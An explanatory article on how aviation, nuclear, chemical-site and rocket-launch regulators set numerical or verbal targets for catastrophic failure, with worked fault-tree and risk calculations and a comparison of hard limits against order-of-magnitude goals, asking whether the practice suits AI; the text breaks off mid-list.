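# Hard Limits or Order-of-Magnitude Goals: How Safety-Critical Industries Set Targets for Catastrophic Failure, and Whether the Practice Carries Over to AI

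## What a safety target for catastrophic failure says

A safety target for catastrophic failure sets how unlikely a disaster must be before a regulator will let an aircraft, a reactor, a rocket or a piece of critical software into service. Regulators need such targets because nobody can build a machine that never fails, so they must decide what chance of disaster is small enough. Some regulators set a numerical limit and reject anything that exceeds it. Others set a number as a goal and let engineers judge whether a design comes close enough, or use a phrase such as "extremely improbable" and back it with design rules. Researchers and policymakers now ask whether developers of AI systems, from self-driving cars to the most capable general-purpose models, should work to similar targets. The answer depends a good deal on what the older targets mean, which is less obvious than it looks from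 the numbers.

### Failures, failure conditions and catastrophes

Much of the vocabulary comes from aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies large airplanes, and its guidance for manufacturers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), distinguishes a failure from a failure condition. A failure happens to a part, as when a pump stops or a sensor sends a wrong reading. A failure condition is the state of the whole airplane, with its effects on the people aboard and nearby, given the phase of flight, the weather and other circumstances. "The pilots cannot control pitch during landing" is a failure condition, and several different sets of failures might lead to it. Safety targets apply to failure conditions because whether people die depends on the state of the airplane.

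The FAA calls a failure condition catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the airplane. A condition that would prevent continued safe flight and landing normally goes into the same class. The class has no upper limit on deaths, so the same target applies to a condition that would kill two people and one that would kill four hundred.

### Probability of what, per what

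The FAA expresses its number as an average probability per flight hour. In principle, an analyst predicts how many times the failure condition will occur over the operating life of every airplane of the type, then divides by their total flight hours. In practice, the analyst estimates the chance of the condition on a typical flight and divides by the length of that flight in hours.

Suppose a manufacturer does this for a new flight-control system and finds one catastrophic failure condition with a probability of 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, or one in about 714 million hours. The usual aviation figure is 10⁻⁹ per hour, or one in a billion hours, and goes back to British work on Concorde. Whether 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ is a small risk depends on whose risk it is. The table below assumes each airplane flies 60,000 hours in its life and a passenger flies 100 hours a year.

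| Who or what bears the risk | Hours of exposure | Expected occurrences at 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One passenger, in one year | 100 | 0.00000014 (1 in 7 million) |
| One airplane, in its whole life | 60,000 | 0.000084 (1 in 12,000) |
| A fleet of 1,000 airplanes | 60 million | 0.084 |
| A fleet of 5,000 airplanes | 300 million | 0.42 |

This one condition poses little risk to the passenger, but the manufacturer of the larger fleet has roughly a one-in-three chance of seeing it happen at least once. An airplane also has many catastrophic failure conditions, each with its own calculation, so the airplane's total risk is the sum of them all.

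Changing the unit also changes the figure. A year is the natural unit for a plant that runs around the clock, and 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour over 8,760 hours comes to about 1 in 80,000 per year. *Definitions and Terminology*, a chapter of safety-engineering terms, puts the chance of dying on German roads at roughly 1 in 15,000 per year and, from a study already two decades old, the chance of dying on a commercial flight at about 1 in 4.5 million per flight. Comparing the two risks depends on how often the traveler flies. On these figures, 300 flights a year would carry the same risk of death as a year on the road.

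The same chapter distinguishes individual risk, the expected harm to one person, from societal risk, the expected harm to everybody. "Expected" here means the average over all outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, an idea of risk that the chapter traces to the mathematician Abraham de Moivre in 1711. The FAA's number is instead the rate at which a condition occurs, not weighted by the number of deaths. The chapter acknowledges that averages can mislead where extreme events are more common than a bell curve would suggest.

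### Two small fault trees

Analysts arrive at a figure like 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ by measuring how often parts fail and calculating how often the failures will coincide, rather than by waiting for accidents. Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is the general name for calculating accident frequency from the ways parts, people and outside events can fail in combination. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), the nuclear industry began to use PRA after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. NASA had tried something similar earlier, got an unacceptably low probability of mission success, and then relied on qualitative methods until it lost the shuttle Challenger in 1986.

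The fault tree is a standard tool for the job, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fault tree handbook* is a standard guide to it. The method is deductive, meaning that the analyst starts with the disaster at the top of the tree and works down to the failures that could cause it.

Take the flight-control system again, with flights of exactly one hour and every part working at takeoff. It has a main channel, which fails at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, and a backup, which fails at 5 × 10⁻⁵. The pilots lose control only if both fail. If the two failures are independent, the probabilities multiply:

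(2 × 10⁻⁵) × (5 × 10⁻⁵) = 1.0 × 10⁻⁹

Two parts that each fail about once in tens of thousands of hours can together give a failure rate of about one in a billion. This makes redundancy attractive, but it also puts the resulting rates far below anything engineers can observe directly.

The second tree has another way to reach the same disaster. Both channels need electricity, which comes from two power supplies, each failing at 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. If both supplies fail, both channels go dead. That pair has a probability of (2 × 10⁻⁵) × (2 × 10⁻⁵) = 0.4 × 10⁻⁹. Either pair is enough to lose the airplane, so the analyst adds:

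1.0 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.4 × 10⁻⁹ = 1.4 × 10⁻⁹

(An exact calculation would subtract the chance that both pairs fail together, but that is around 10⁻¹⁹.) Engineers call a set of failures that is just enough to cause the disaster a minimal cut set. To calculate a fault tree, they mostly multiply the probabilities within each cut set and then add the results.

The result is sensitive to things that look like details, even when every part remains equally reliable. If the average flight lasts two and a half hours, each part has two and a half times as long to fail, so each product grows by a factor of 6.25, and dividing by the flight length gives 3.5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. The result changes even more if the backup's failure is latent, meaning that nobody detects it when it happens, and mechanics check the backup only every 1,000 hours. The FAA estimates the probability of a latent failure as its rate times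 its exposure time, here 5 × 10⁻⁵ × 1,000, or 5%. Multiplying that by the main channel's 2 × 10⁻⁵ raises the probability of the first cut set from one in a billion to one in a million.

The assumption that matters most is independence. The general rule for two failures is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given that A has happened)

and only when A tells us nothing about B does the second term shrink to the plain failure rate of B. Suppose that one in every hundred failures of the main channel comes from something that takes out the backup as well. Then the chance of losing both is at least 2 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.01, or 2 × 10⁻⁷, two hundred times the figure from the first tree. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The FAA's list of possible sources is long and rather ordinary: leaking fluid, a small fire, excessive voltage, a sensor that feeds several systems, a mechanic's error, a mistake in the requirements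 from which engineers designed both channels.

Multiplying probabilities more precisely will not reveal a shared cause, so engineers have to look for one, and the FAA recommends three kinds of search. In a zonal analysis, engineers check what sits next to what in each part of the airplane. They also study outside events such as bird strikes and burst tires one at a time, and check every pair of failures in the fault tree for a shared weakness in design, manufacture or maintenance. Ruijters and Stoelinga, who surveyed over 150 papers on fault trees, accordingly group common-cause failures with the qualitative methods, alongside the listing of cut sets, and treat the calculation of probabilities separately. The FAA's definition of a single failure includes any set of failures that the applicant cannot show to be independent. Because the FAA forbids designs in which a single failure leads to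 catastrophe, a low calculated probability is not enough if the applicant has left a shared cause unexamined.

### Words or numbers, binding or guiding

Safety targets for catastrophic failure differ in two separate ways: whether they are stated in words or as a number, and whether they are binding or guiding. A design that misses a binding target cannot go into service, whereas missing a guiding target is a reason for concern that other evidence may outweigh. People often conflate these two differences when they describe the choice of target as one between qualitative and numerical standards.

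| | Binds | Guides |
|---|---|---|
| **Number** | Hard limit: a calculated value above 10⁻⁹ means refusal | Order-of-magnitude goal: 10⁻⁹ marks the region to aim for |
| **Words** | Verbal criterion in a regulation: a catastrophe must be "extremely improbable" | Design advice: add redundancy, keep the backups apart |

A hard limit is a number that the regulated party may not exceed. British practice adds a duty to reduce risk below the limit where that is reasonably practicable. An order-of-magnitude goal is a number that indicates roughly how much risk is intended, and it is meant to be used with judgment. The US nuclear regulator's numerical health objectives are also guides rather than binding limits. A verbal criterion is a requirement stated in words, and it can be either binding or a guide.

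In US aircraft certification, the legally binding target is stated in words, not as a number. The regulation requires that catastrophic failure conditions be "extremely improbable". The 10⁻⁹ figure appears in guidance, which the FAA says does not bind the public and describes only one acceptable way to comply. Meeting the figure provides some evidence of compliance, but it may not be enough, and the FAA will not accept the figure at all if experience indicates that the failure condition can occur.

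The same number can also be a binding limit in one part of a rule and only guidance for another. When the FAA revised the regulation, it proposed that wherever a manufacturer could not practically eliminate a significant latent failure, the chance of that failure between inspections should not exceed 1 in 1,000, unless that too was impractical. Garmin, which makes avionics, objected that the figure would apply even to latent failures that cause harm only in combination with several others. In the final rule, *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the FAA moved the figure from that clause to guidance. For catastrophes that need only two failures, either of which could be latent for more than one flight, the rule still limits the probability of the latent failures, and the agency's worked example uses 1 in 1,000. One combination in the example has an overall probability of exactly 10⁻⁹ but still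 does not comply, because its latent failure has a probability of 4 in 1,000.

Now put the flight-control system, at 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, through each form of target.

The system fails a hard limit of 10⁻⁹. The two channels use up the whole allowance by themselves, so better power supplies would not be enough. The manufacturer has to either improve a channel or change the calculation. If the calculation uses an average flight of 42 minutes instead of an hour, the same hardware comes out at 0.98 × 10⁻⁹ and passes.

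Under a goal "on the order of" 10⁻⁹ it meets the number comfortably. The FAA accepts a factor of three for catastrophic conditions, so anything up to 3 × 10⁻⁹ qualifies, and it may allow more case by case. Its reason is that failure-rate data are seldom precise enough for finer distinctions. If engineers know each rate in the example only to within a factor of two, the true answer could lie anywhere from 0.35 × 10⁻⁹ to 5.6 × 10⁻⁹, and the gap between 1.0 and 1.4 means very little. (A factor of three is an edge too, of course. The same system on flights of two and a half hours, at 3.5 × 10⁻⁹, falls just outside it.)

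The calculation alone does not settle whether a failure condition is "extremely improbable". The FAA defines such a condition as one that nobody anticipates during the total operational life of all airplanes of the type, so an engineer has to consider the whole fleet. With 1,000 airplanes, the expected number of occurrences is 0.084, and most people would probably not anticipate the event. With 5,000 it is 0.42, or about a one-in-three chance of at least one occurrence, and the definition gives no figure for deciding whether that counts as anticipated. The engineer will also want to know whether similar systems have failed in service and how hard anyone looked for shared causes, and may reasonably give those answers more weight than the calculated figure of 1.4.

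### Where the positions part

The form of the target matters partly because calculated probabilities are less reliable than measured ones. The figure in the example depends on failure rates, an assumed flight length and a claim that failures are independent, and no manufacturer can fly a billion hours before the first delivery to check it. Can anyone show that a catastrophe is this unlikely, or only that the arithmetic is correct? How closely have such calculations matched the accident record in industries with decades of data?

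Some causes of catastrophic failure have no failure rate. A pump wears out, but a mistake in a specification or a computer program is there from the first day and does harm only when particular circumstances expose it. A safety target can either include such mistakes or leave them out of the calculation, to be controlled through careful development. If they account for a large share of disasters, a target that leaves them out may provide little protection.

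Another disagreement is over how much discretion regulators should have. A hard limit takes discretion away from the regulator, and so from anyone putting pressure on the regulator, but it also gives applicants a single figure to steer their calculations toward. Officials who can use their judgment can reject a favorable figure they don't believe, but they can also approve a system despite a bad one. Which is the greater danger, and does the answer change for frontier AI models, for which nobody has a table of component failure rates?

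## The case for hard numerical limits

Someone who lives beside a chemical plant bears a risk that the plant's owner creates and controls. If officials decide case by case how much risk is too much, that person's safety depends on how they weigh it against jobs, investment and deadlines. Defenders of hard limits want to settle the question before anyone has a particular plant or rocket to defend. Their argument goes roughly like this:

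1. Everyone whom a hazardous activity endangers has a claim to some minimum of protection, even where it costs more than society as a whole would gain from it.
2. Officials who are free to weigh that protection against other things will sometimes give it up under pressure, and outsiders may never notice.
3. A number in law makes this harder. Applicants, neighbors and judges can all compare it with the calculated risk of any design, and officials cannot change it without saying so.
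4. Analysts can calculate the risk accurately enough for the comparison to mean something.
5. The law should therefore state a maximum risk and forbid anything above it.

These arguments hold even if the chosen number is not the only correct one. A speed limit of 50 is no more correct than one of 48, but drivers know what it is and the police can enforce it.

Defenders of hard limits argue that people are entitled to a minimum of protection even where cost-benefit analysis would not justify it. Suppose four people live in a farmhouse where each has a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of dying in an accident at the plant, and removing the danger would cost €20 million. The work would prevent an average of one death every 250 years, so it would probably fail a cost-benefit test. Under a hard limit, the owner would still have to improve the plant or buy the house. *Safety Standards*, a page of a TU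 Delft engineering textbook, makes the milder claim that economic optimization is often not enough where people's lives are at risk. Even Jongejan (2008), who judges policy by total costs and benefits in *How safe is safe enough?*, finds room for individual limits, because preventing large risks to individuals can raise total welfare if people mind such risks disproportionately.

### The Dutch limit around hazardous sites

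Dutch law applies a limit of this kind to the land around hazardous sites. For each point on the map, an analyst calculates the yearly chance that an accident at the site would kill a person who stayed there all year, unprotected. Contours then join the points of equal risk. Hospitals, schools and housing denser than two homes per hectare may not stand inside the one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) contour, but the law does not restrict the risk on empty land. Jongejan records that the External Safety Decree of 2004 gave this limit legal force, after which authorities had to refuse a permit for any housing project or plant modification that would put such buildings inside the contour. Ale, Hartford and Slater (2021), in *Living with Legacy Risk*, add that houses already inside it must be removed.

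The imaginary resident never goes out and never takes cover, so the calculated risk does not depend on who actually lives in the house. A developer can check the risk contours before buying the land. Ale and colleagues see this predictability as much of the appeal, especially in legal systems descended from Roman law, where people may do whatever the law does not forbid and so need to know exactly what it forbids.

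The one-in-a-million limit has two reported origins, and neither shows that it is the right amount of risk. After a run of chemical accidents in the 1970s and early 1980s, the Dutch government set out its limits in a policy paper called *Premises for Risk Management*, which went to parliament in 1989. Officials had compared industrial risk with the risks of traffic and flooding, and had judged that the cost of the limits would not be excessive. For floods, they assumed that an average resident had a yearly chance of drowning of about 10⁻⁷. That estimate traces back to the sea defenses planned after the flood of 1953, which killed 1,835 people. The planners had designed for a water level with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000, and several historians of the episode suspect that they simply found it a nice number. Ale and colleagues now think the drowning estimate was too low. Jongejan traces the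 10⁻⁶ that regulators use in many countries to two cancer researchers who needed a figure for "negligible risk"; US agencies took up the idea, and it spread. A defender of the limit can reply that somebody had to choose a number, and that choosing one publicly is better than leaving many people to choose their own in private.

The limit for industrial sites was still 10⁻⁶ when Ale and colleagues wrote in 2021, but the government has accepted higher limits for other risks. In 2013, after new calculations showed that flood risk was higher than anyone had assumed, it decided that nobody's yearly risk of drowning should exceed 10⁻⁵, ten times the industrial limit. It argued that floods have natural causes and that a lower limit would cost too much. It also applied the flood limit to earthquakes in Groningen, where decades of gas extraction had been shaking some 200,000 houses, because reducing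 that risk to 10⁻⁶ would have meant demolishing homes and building new ones. Gas extraction is an industrial activity, so the argument from natural causes did not apply, and cost seems to have decided the matter.

This is evidence against the idea that a hard limit will not change when compliance gets expensive. It is weaker evidence against the premise that officials cannot relax a limit quietly, since the government had to announce a different number and give reasons that its critics could attack.

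An individual limit also doesn't restrict how many people might die at once. If 5,000 people live just outside the contour, each of them has an acceptable risk, but one explosion could still kill hundreds. The Dutch therefore have a second criterion for societal risk: accidents that kill N or more people should happen at a given site no more often than 10⁻³/N² per year. That allows an accident with ten or more deaths once in 100,000 years, and one with a hundred or more once in 10 million years. Officials drew up this criterion for stations selling liquefied petroleum gas and later extended it to all hazardous sites. Jongejan thinks the uniformity is a mistake. He argues that societal criteria serve efficiency, so they should ideally vary between industries, as the cost of reducing risk does. If he is right, the argument from equal treatment supports a single limit on each person's risk but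 doesn't justify using one number for everything.

### The limits on rocket launches

In the United States, a company may launch a rocket only if the risks to the public meet all the numerical limits in *Safety criteria*, the current rule in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations).

| Who or what is at risk | Limit for one launch |
|---|---|
| The public, taken together | 1 × 10⁻⁴ expected casualties |
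| Any one member of the public | 1 × 10⁻⁶ probability of becoming a casualty |
| Workers at neighboring sites, taken together | 2 × 10⁻⁴ expected casualties |
| Any one of those workers | 1 × 10⁻⁵ probability of becoming a casualty |
| Aircraft | 1 × 10⁻⁶ probability of a hit by dangerous debris |

The first limit corresponds to an average of one casualty in 10,000 launches. Reentry has a separate allowance of the same size.

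To show compliance, the operator's analysts list the ways the rocket could fail in each phase of flight. For each, they estimate where the debris would land, how large an area it would endanger, how many people are there and how well buildings would shelter them. They then add the risks from toxic gas and distant blast. As a much simplified example that counts only debris, suppose the rocket has a 2% chance of breaking up over a region with four people per square kilometer, and its fragments would endanger a total of 1,000 square meters, or 0.001 square kilometers. If it breaks up, the expected number of casualties is 0.001 × 4 = 0.004. Multiplying by the 2% chance gives 8 × 10⁻⁵, which is within the limit.

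The 2% is the least certain number in that calculation. The FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) gave the example of the Delta II, a rocket with nine failures in 227 launches. Analysts using equally valid methods put its average chance of failure per mission anywhere from under 2% to over 4%, depending on whether and how they counted improvements in its reliability. Using 4% in the example above raises the result to 1.6 × 10⁻⁴, which puts the same rocket on the same route over the limit. Estimates for new rockets are even less certain. For one that has flown twice without failing, the FAA's method gave a 28% chance of failure, with about a one-in-five chance that the true figure was at least double that.

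The agency therefore decided to state the limit to one significant digit, which caused the sharpest dispute of the rulemaking. A calculated risk of 149 × 10⁻⁶ rounds down to 1 × 10⁻⁴ and passes. ACTA, a company that had developed a tool for estimating the uncertainty in these calculations, objected that this raised the limit by half and that the difference between 100 and 149 was "real and significant". It suggested a limit of 9 × 10⁻⁵, which rounding would raise to 95 × 10⁻⁶. The FAA replied that the uncertainty in the failure probability alone makes a second digit meaningless. The FAA was probably right about that, although rounding does raise the limit as ACTA said. The limit is therefore imprecise, much as aviation's goal is with its factor of three. But a launch at 3 × 10⁻⁴ is still over the limit, and the engineers cannot argue that it is close enough.

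Launch companies can ask for a waiver. Before 2016 the limit was 30 × 10⁻⁶ for each of three hazards (debris, toxic release and distant blast), and the FAA sometimes waived it. In 2014 the agency published a notice authorizing up to 218 × 10⁻⁶ for a test flight of NASA's Orion capsule, although it later said that this figure had wrongly included planned impacts outside the scope of the limit. The rocket company Blue Origin saw waivers as evidence that the official limit was not the real one. It pointed out that federal launch ranges had accepted as much as 1 × 10⁻³ for some government reentries, and asked the FAA to make that the limit for everyone. The FAA refused, arguing that a regulator should set the everyday criterion below the level it might accept in unusual circumstances. It added that the waivers it had granted always stayed below risks already approved for government launches.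 According to XCOR, another launch company, the FAA had never waived the limit on individual risk.

Blue Origin had a point, because a limit that officials waive whenever it becomes inconvenient leaves them as much discretion as they had before. The FAA also wanted fewer waivers, and estimated that its new limit would save $8.3 million to $16.7 million, mainly by reducing paperwork and delays. Still, the way the FAA changed the number fits the defenders' account fairly well. The Air Force had relaxed its own limit in 2010, after more than 5,000 launches. The FAA published its proposal in 2014, took comments from nine parties and answered them in print before the change took effect in 2016. Orbital Sciences asked it to leave a related figure out of the rule in case the federal ranges changed theirs. The agency replied that it could not change its requirements without notice and comment, however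 it worded them.

### The British alternative

Britain also uses numbers, but most decisions concern risks that fall between them. British law requires employers to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". According to guidance from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE, 2025), this is the same test as ALARP, in which employers weigh the risk that a measure would avoid against the money, time and trouble it would take. The interpretation goes back to *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), in which the court held that an employer may decline a precaution only if the sacrifice is in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

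HSE introduced the numbers when it was the nuclear regulator. During the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor in the 1980s, the inspector found that outsiders could not understand how HSE applied the test, and he told it to explain why the public should tolerate the risk that remained. HSE responded by dividing risk into three regions. Risk above an upper level is intolerable. Risk below a lower level is broadly acceptable, and the regulator does not ask for further proof. Between the two levels, the operator has to show that the risk is ALARP. HSE set the levels for a member of the public at a yearly chance of death of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* later extended the scheme beyond nuclear power.

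Suppose a plant exposes each of 200 neighbors to a 5 × 10⁻⁵ risk of death per year. This is fifty times the Dutch limit, so their houses would not be allowed there. In Britain it is half the intolerable level, and the operator would have to consider what else it could do to reduce the risk. A new shutdown system that removed the risk for 40 years would prevent 0.4 deaths on average, a benefit of £800,000 if preventing a death is valued at £2 million. If the system cost £1 million, it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the operator would still have to install it because the cost is not grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The operator could decline if the system cost £50 million.

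Under ALARP, unlike under a bare limit, an operator who meets the limit still has a duty to reduce risk. Critics of hard limits say that without this duty, industries will let their risks drift up to the limit. Ale and colleagues reply that some motorists do drive at the speed limit when they should go slower, but the roads are still safer for having one. This shows that a limit is better than nothing, which few supporters of ALARP would deny, since ALARP also sets an upper limit. The better reply is that ALARP depends on negotiation. British operators bargain with the regulator over what is practicable, either side can reopen the bargain later, and neither the company nor its neighbors can predict the outcome. Ale and colleagues warn that, under enough pressure, a duty to keep risk "as low as reasonably achievable" can become permission to run as much risk as regulators allow.

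Ale (2005), in *Tolerable or Acceptable*, observes that the same number can therefore serve different purposes in the two countries. One in a million is the highest risk that Dutch law permits near houses, while in Britain it is roughly the level at which a risk stops being worth debating. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* describes Dutch criteria as covering both existing and new situations, whereas the British criteria for land use concern new development near existing plants. Dutch officials have to choose a limit that the country could accept even if every site reached it, but British officials can set a looser one because the duty to reduce risk continues below it.

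Ale was surprised to find that land use and levels of risk nevertheless come out very similar. This is only one comparison, and it covers only industrial accidents. Still, it weakens the argument that hard limits save more lives, without suggesting that they save fewer. If the outcomes are about equal, the case for a binding number has to rest on predictability and equal treatment.

### When the analyst knows the passing mark

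A binding number may also distort the calculation that regulators compare with it. Youngblood and Dezfuli (2019), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis Support to Decision-Making for New Systems*, describe how this can happen without anyone cheating. Analysts with a target to meet may concentrate on the subsystems they can model with the least uncertainty, because reviewers will find the result more convincing. To lower the figure, they may take credit for barely adequate equipment. Once the result looks good enough, they spend less effort on the model.

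That last habit can bias the result by itself. Suppose the true figure for a launch is 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ expected casualties, and the analyst has made two mistakes, one that doubles the calculated risk and one that halves it. The mistakes cancel out, so the calculation gives the true figure, which is over the limit. The analyst then looks for excessive caution, finds the first mistake and corrects it, which lowers the figure to 0.8 × 10⁻⁴. The launch now passes, so nobody has a reason to look for the second mistake, and the reported risk remains half the true risk even though every step was honest.

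It is hard to say how often this happens. Youngblood and Dezfuli describe a possible example, in which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission told every nuclear plant to examine itself for weaknesses. The commission set no official target, but most plants reported core damage frequencies well below the one they thought it had in mind. The plants may really have been that safe. But if the operators were aiming for a number, they did so without a hard limit, so turning limits into goals would not eliminate the problem. It would only lower the stakes, since an applicant who narrowly misses a goal can still make a case on other evidence.

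Defenders of hard limits mainly reply that regulators can prescribe how to do the calculation, have someone independent check it, and leave a margin for error. The launch rule contains some of each. Under the eCFR text, an operator's method must give results at least as cautious as those from past mishaps, tests or more detailed models. The operator must also appoint a safety official with direct access to the person who approves the launch. After each flight, it must compare the data with its assumptions and resolve any inconsistency before flying that vehicle again.

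Prescribing a method works best against applicants who would deliberately choose a favorable one. An applicant who has to use the regulator's population data and failure model cannot substitute more favorable ones, and two designs that go through the same procedure are easier to compare. But any errors in the official method then affect every assessment, and regulators have not always been able to agree on a method. For an early Falcon 9 launch, two federal ranges produced failure probabilities that differed by about 40%, and the FAA accepted both as valid. The FAA's *High Consequence Event Protection* (2024), its later guidance on flights that could cause unusually severe harm, describes an acceptable method but allows alternatives that are equally safe, which gives applicants back some of the choice.

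Independent review is limited by how independent and knowledgeable the reviewer is. The launch rule gives its safety official wide authority to examine the operation, but the operator appoints that official. An outside reviewer can more easily resist deadline pressure, though even a very good one will have trouble spotting a failure mode that nobody has thought of.

Margins may be the most useful reply, especially where they do not depend on the disputed figure. The launch rule also requires protection against severe accidents over areas the operator does not control, and one way to comply is to show that no foreseeable failure would cause more than 1 × 10⁻³ expected casualties *if it happened*. The rocket in the earlier example would cause 4 × 10⁻³, so it needs a system for aborting the flight or a record of reliability that the FAA accepts. Arguing that the chance of failure is 2% and not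 4% would not remove this requirement. British minimum standards work similarly. Holmes, giving a personal view from inside HSE in *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks*, writes that controls must at least follow authoritative good practice, whatever the estimated risk. Youngblood and Dezfuli likewise point to the rules that require reactors and crewed spacecraft to tolerate failures. They recommend working backward from the target to determine how reliable each part would have to be, then checking whether anyone can build it and keep it that reliable.

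These safeguards answer the objection fairly well for rockets because rockets fail often enough to study. An analyst who claims a 2% failure probability for a vehicle with nine failures in 227 launches has to explain what changed. The absence of public casualties is much weaker evidence that the risk calculations are accurate. If all 5,000 of the Air Force's launches had been at the old limit for all three hazards, the expected number of casualties would have been 0.45, or 0.9 if the true risk was twice the calculated risk. Having no casualties would be unsurprising in either case.

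At 10⁻⁹ per hour, there are no failures of the whole system to count, so a reviewer has little to examine except the model. A hard limit is easiest to defend where someone is likely to find out if an applicant's number is wrong, which may help explain which limits regulators have been willing to make binding. US aviation rules limit some latent failures to 1 in 1,000, a level that can be checked against maintenance records, but leave the 10⁻⁹ figure in guidance. The US nuclear regulator deleted its quantitative health objectives from a rule.

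## The case for order-of-magnitude goals: aircraft certification

The figure of one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour came from rounded accident statistics and a guess. The failure probability that engineers calculate for a new airplane can easily be several times too high or too low, and no test would reveal the error. A design can also meet the figure and still have a weakness that an experienced engineer would want removed. A regulator who accepted every design below 10⁻⁹ and rejected every design above it would therefore sometimes choose the more dangerous of two airplanes. Supporters of order-of-magnitude goals conclude that a calculated probability is one piece of evidence about a design.

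### Where one in a billion comes from

The usual derivation starts from accident records. Historically, large airplanes had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the airplane's own systems accounted for roughly a tenth of these. Regulators decided that a new design should do no worse, which allowed one accident caused by systems in every ten million hours. But nobody can check a design against that total until engineers have analyzed every system on the airplane, and by then it is late to discover a problem. Regulators therefore assumed that an airplane has about a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share of the total:

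10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

Only the accident rate and the one-tenth share come from experience, and both are rounded. Asking new airplanes to match old ones was a policy choice, since regulators could have asked for a tenfold improvement. The hundred failure conditions are an assumption. The real number depends partly on how an analyst divides them. Loss of pitch control might count as one condition or as three (during takeoff, cruise and landing), and counting it as three triples the risk it is allowed. Giving each condition an equal share of the risk is also a convenience, because some hazards are much cheaper to suppress than others.

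If regulators had assumed 30 conditions, the same arithmetic would have given 3.3 × 10⁻⁹, and with 300 it would have given 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. The derivation can justify the target's order of magnitude, but not a distinction between 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ and 1.4 × 10⁻⁹.

The goal applies to each failure condition separately, so it does not limit an airplane's total risk. In a fleet of 1,000 airplanes that each fly 60,000 hours, a failure condition at exactly 10⁻⁹ per flight hour would occur 0.06 times on average over the life of the fleet. If the airplanes had 100 such conditions, the fleet would have six accidents on average. With 200, it would have twelve, and each condition would still meet the goal. A hard limit on each condition would not limit the total either.

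### Words first, then numbers

Early aircraft designers did not use probabilities. Regulators assumed that any one thing might fail and asked whether the airplane would survive. As airplanes came to rely on more functions for safe flight, it became harder to tell how much redundancy was enough. According to its current guidance, the FAA began in 1982 to attach numbers to the verbal terms in its regulation, to supplement engineering judgment when engineers chose to calculate probabilities.

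The FAA's 1988 guidance, AC 25.1309-1A, also set order-of-magnitude goals rather than hard limits. Its methods were "not mandatory", and compliance was to rest on "experienced engineering and operational judgment". It called for an "inverse relationship" between the probability of a failure condition and its severity, a principle the FAA has kept. It defined an extremely improbable condition as one with a probability "on the order of" 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less. Conditions with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ were all classed as "improbable", though that range spans a factor of ten thousand.

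Engineers found the class too broad. In 2002 an advisory group drafted a replacement that split it in two, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) took up the group's recommendations in 2003. American manufacturers followed the draft for more than twenty years before the FAA adopted it. The FAA now says its requirements for catastrophic, hazardous and major failure conditions match EASA's in structure and intent. The current American guidance, AC 25.1309-1B, sets out the scale as follows.

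| Severity of the failure condition | It must be no more likely than | Meaning in words | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor: slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | Probable | Expected at least once in the life of each airplane | On the order of 10⁻³ or less |
| Major: a significant loss of safety margin | Remote | Not expected on every airplane, but possible several times across a number of them | On the order of 10⁻⁵ or less |
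| Hazardous: a large loss of safety margin, or a small number of deaths | Extremely remote | Possible a few times in the life of all airplanes of the type | On the order of 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic: multiple deaths, usually with loss of the airplane | Extremely improbable | Not expected in the life of all airplanes of the type | On the order of 10⁻⁹ or less |

The words and numbers match fairly well. In the fleet of 1,000 airplanes, a condition at 10⁻⁷ would occur six times, which is reasonably "a few". A condition at 10⁻⁵ would occur 600 times, which is a lot for "several". The FAA also allows less slack for more probable conditions, with a factor of three for only the two rarest classes and a factor of two for remote conditions.

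### From a hazard to a finding of compliance

A thrust reverser directs an engine's thrust forward to slow the airplane after landing. In 1991 one deployed in flight on a Lauda Air Boeing 767, which crashed and killed all 223 people aboard. In its 2022 proposal for the new rule, the FAA explains that the airplane had taken off with a contaminated control valve that nobody had detected. The reverser deployed when a short circuit also occurred.

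If a manufacturer were designing a reverser with the same weakness today, the safety assessment would begin with a functional hazard assessment. Before they know much about the hardware, engineers go through each function of the airplane and ask what would happen if it stopped working or worked at the wrong time. For "reverser deploys in flight," they consider the phase of flight, the weather, what else might have failed, and whether the pilots could notice and respond in time. If the pilots could not fly the airplane to a safe landing, the engineers classify the condition as catastrophic.

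Because of that classification, the reverser's deployment in flight must be extremely improbable, and no single failure may cause it. The classification also determines how rigorously the manufacturer must specify, build and check the system. The FAA uses these requirements for rigor to deal with design mistakes, including those in software.

Next the engineers look for ways the reverser could deploy. They check whether the valve and the wiring share a power source, a compartment or a maintenance procedure, and they estimate how often each fails. Say the valve fails unnoticed at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, and mechanics inspect it every 1,000 hours. The chance that it has already failed is then up to 1 in 1,000. If short circuits occur at 10⁻⁶ per hour, the calculation gives

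(1 ÷ 1,000) × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

which meets the goal. But this is an average over all flights, and no passenger is on the average flight. On 999 flights in 1,000 the valve works, and a short circuit alone does no harm. On the remaining flight nothing protects the airplane except the absence of a short circuit, and the probability of disaster is 10⁻⁶ per hour, a thousand times the goal. The average looks the same whether the risk is spread evenly or falls on a few unlucky airplanes.

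The FAA's 2024 rule therefore adds requirements for a catastrophe that takes only two failures, either of which could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer has to show that:

- adding further fault tolerance is impractical;
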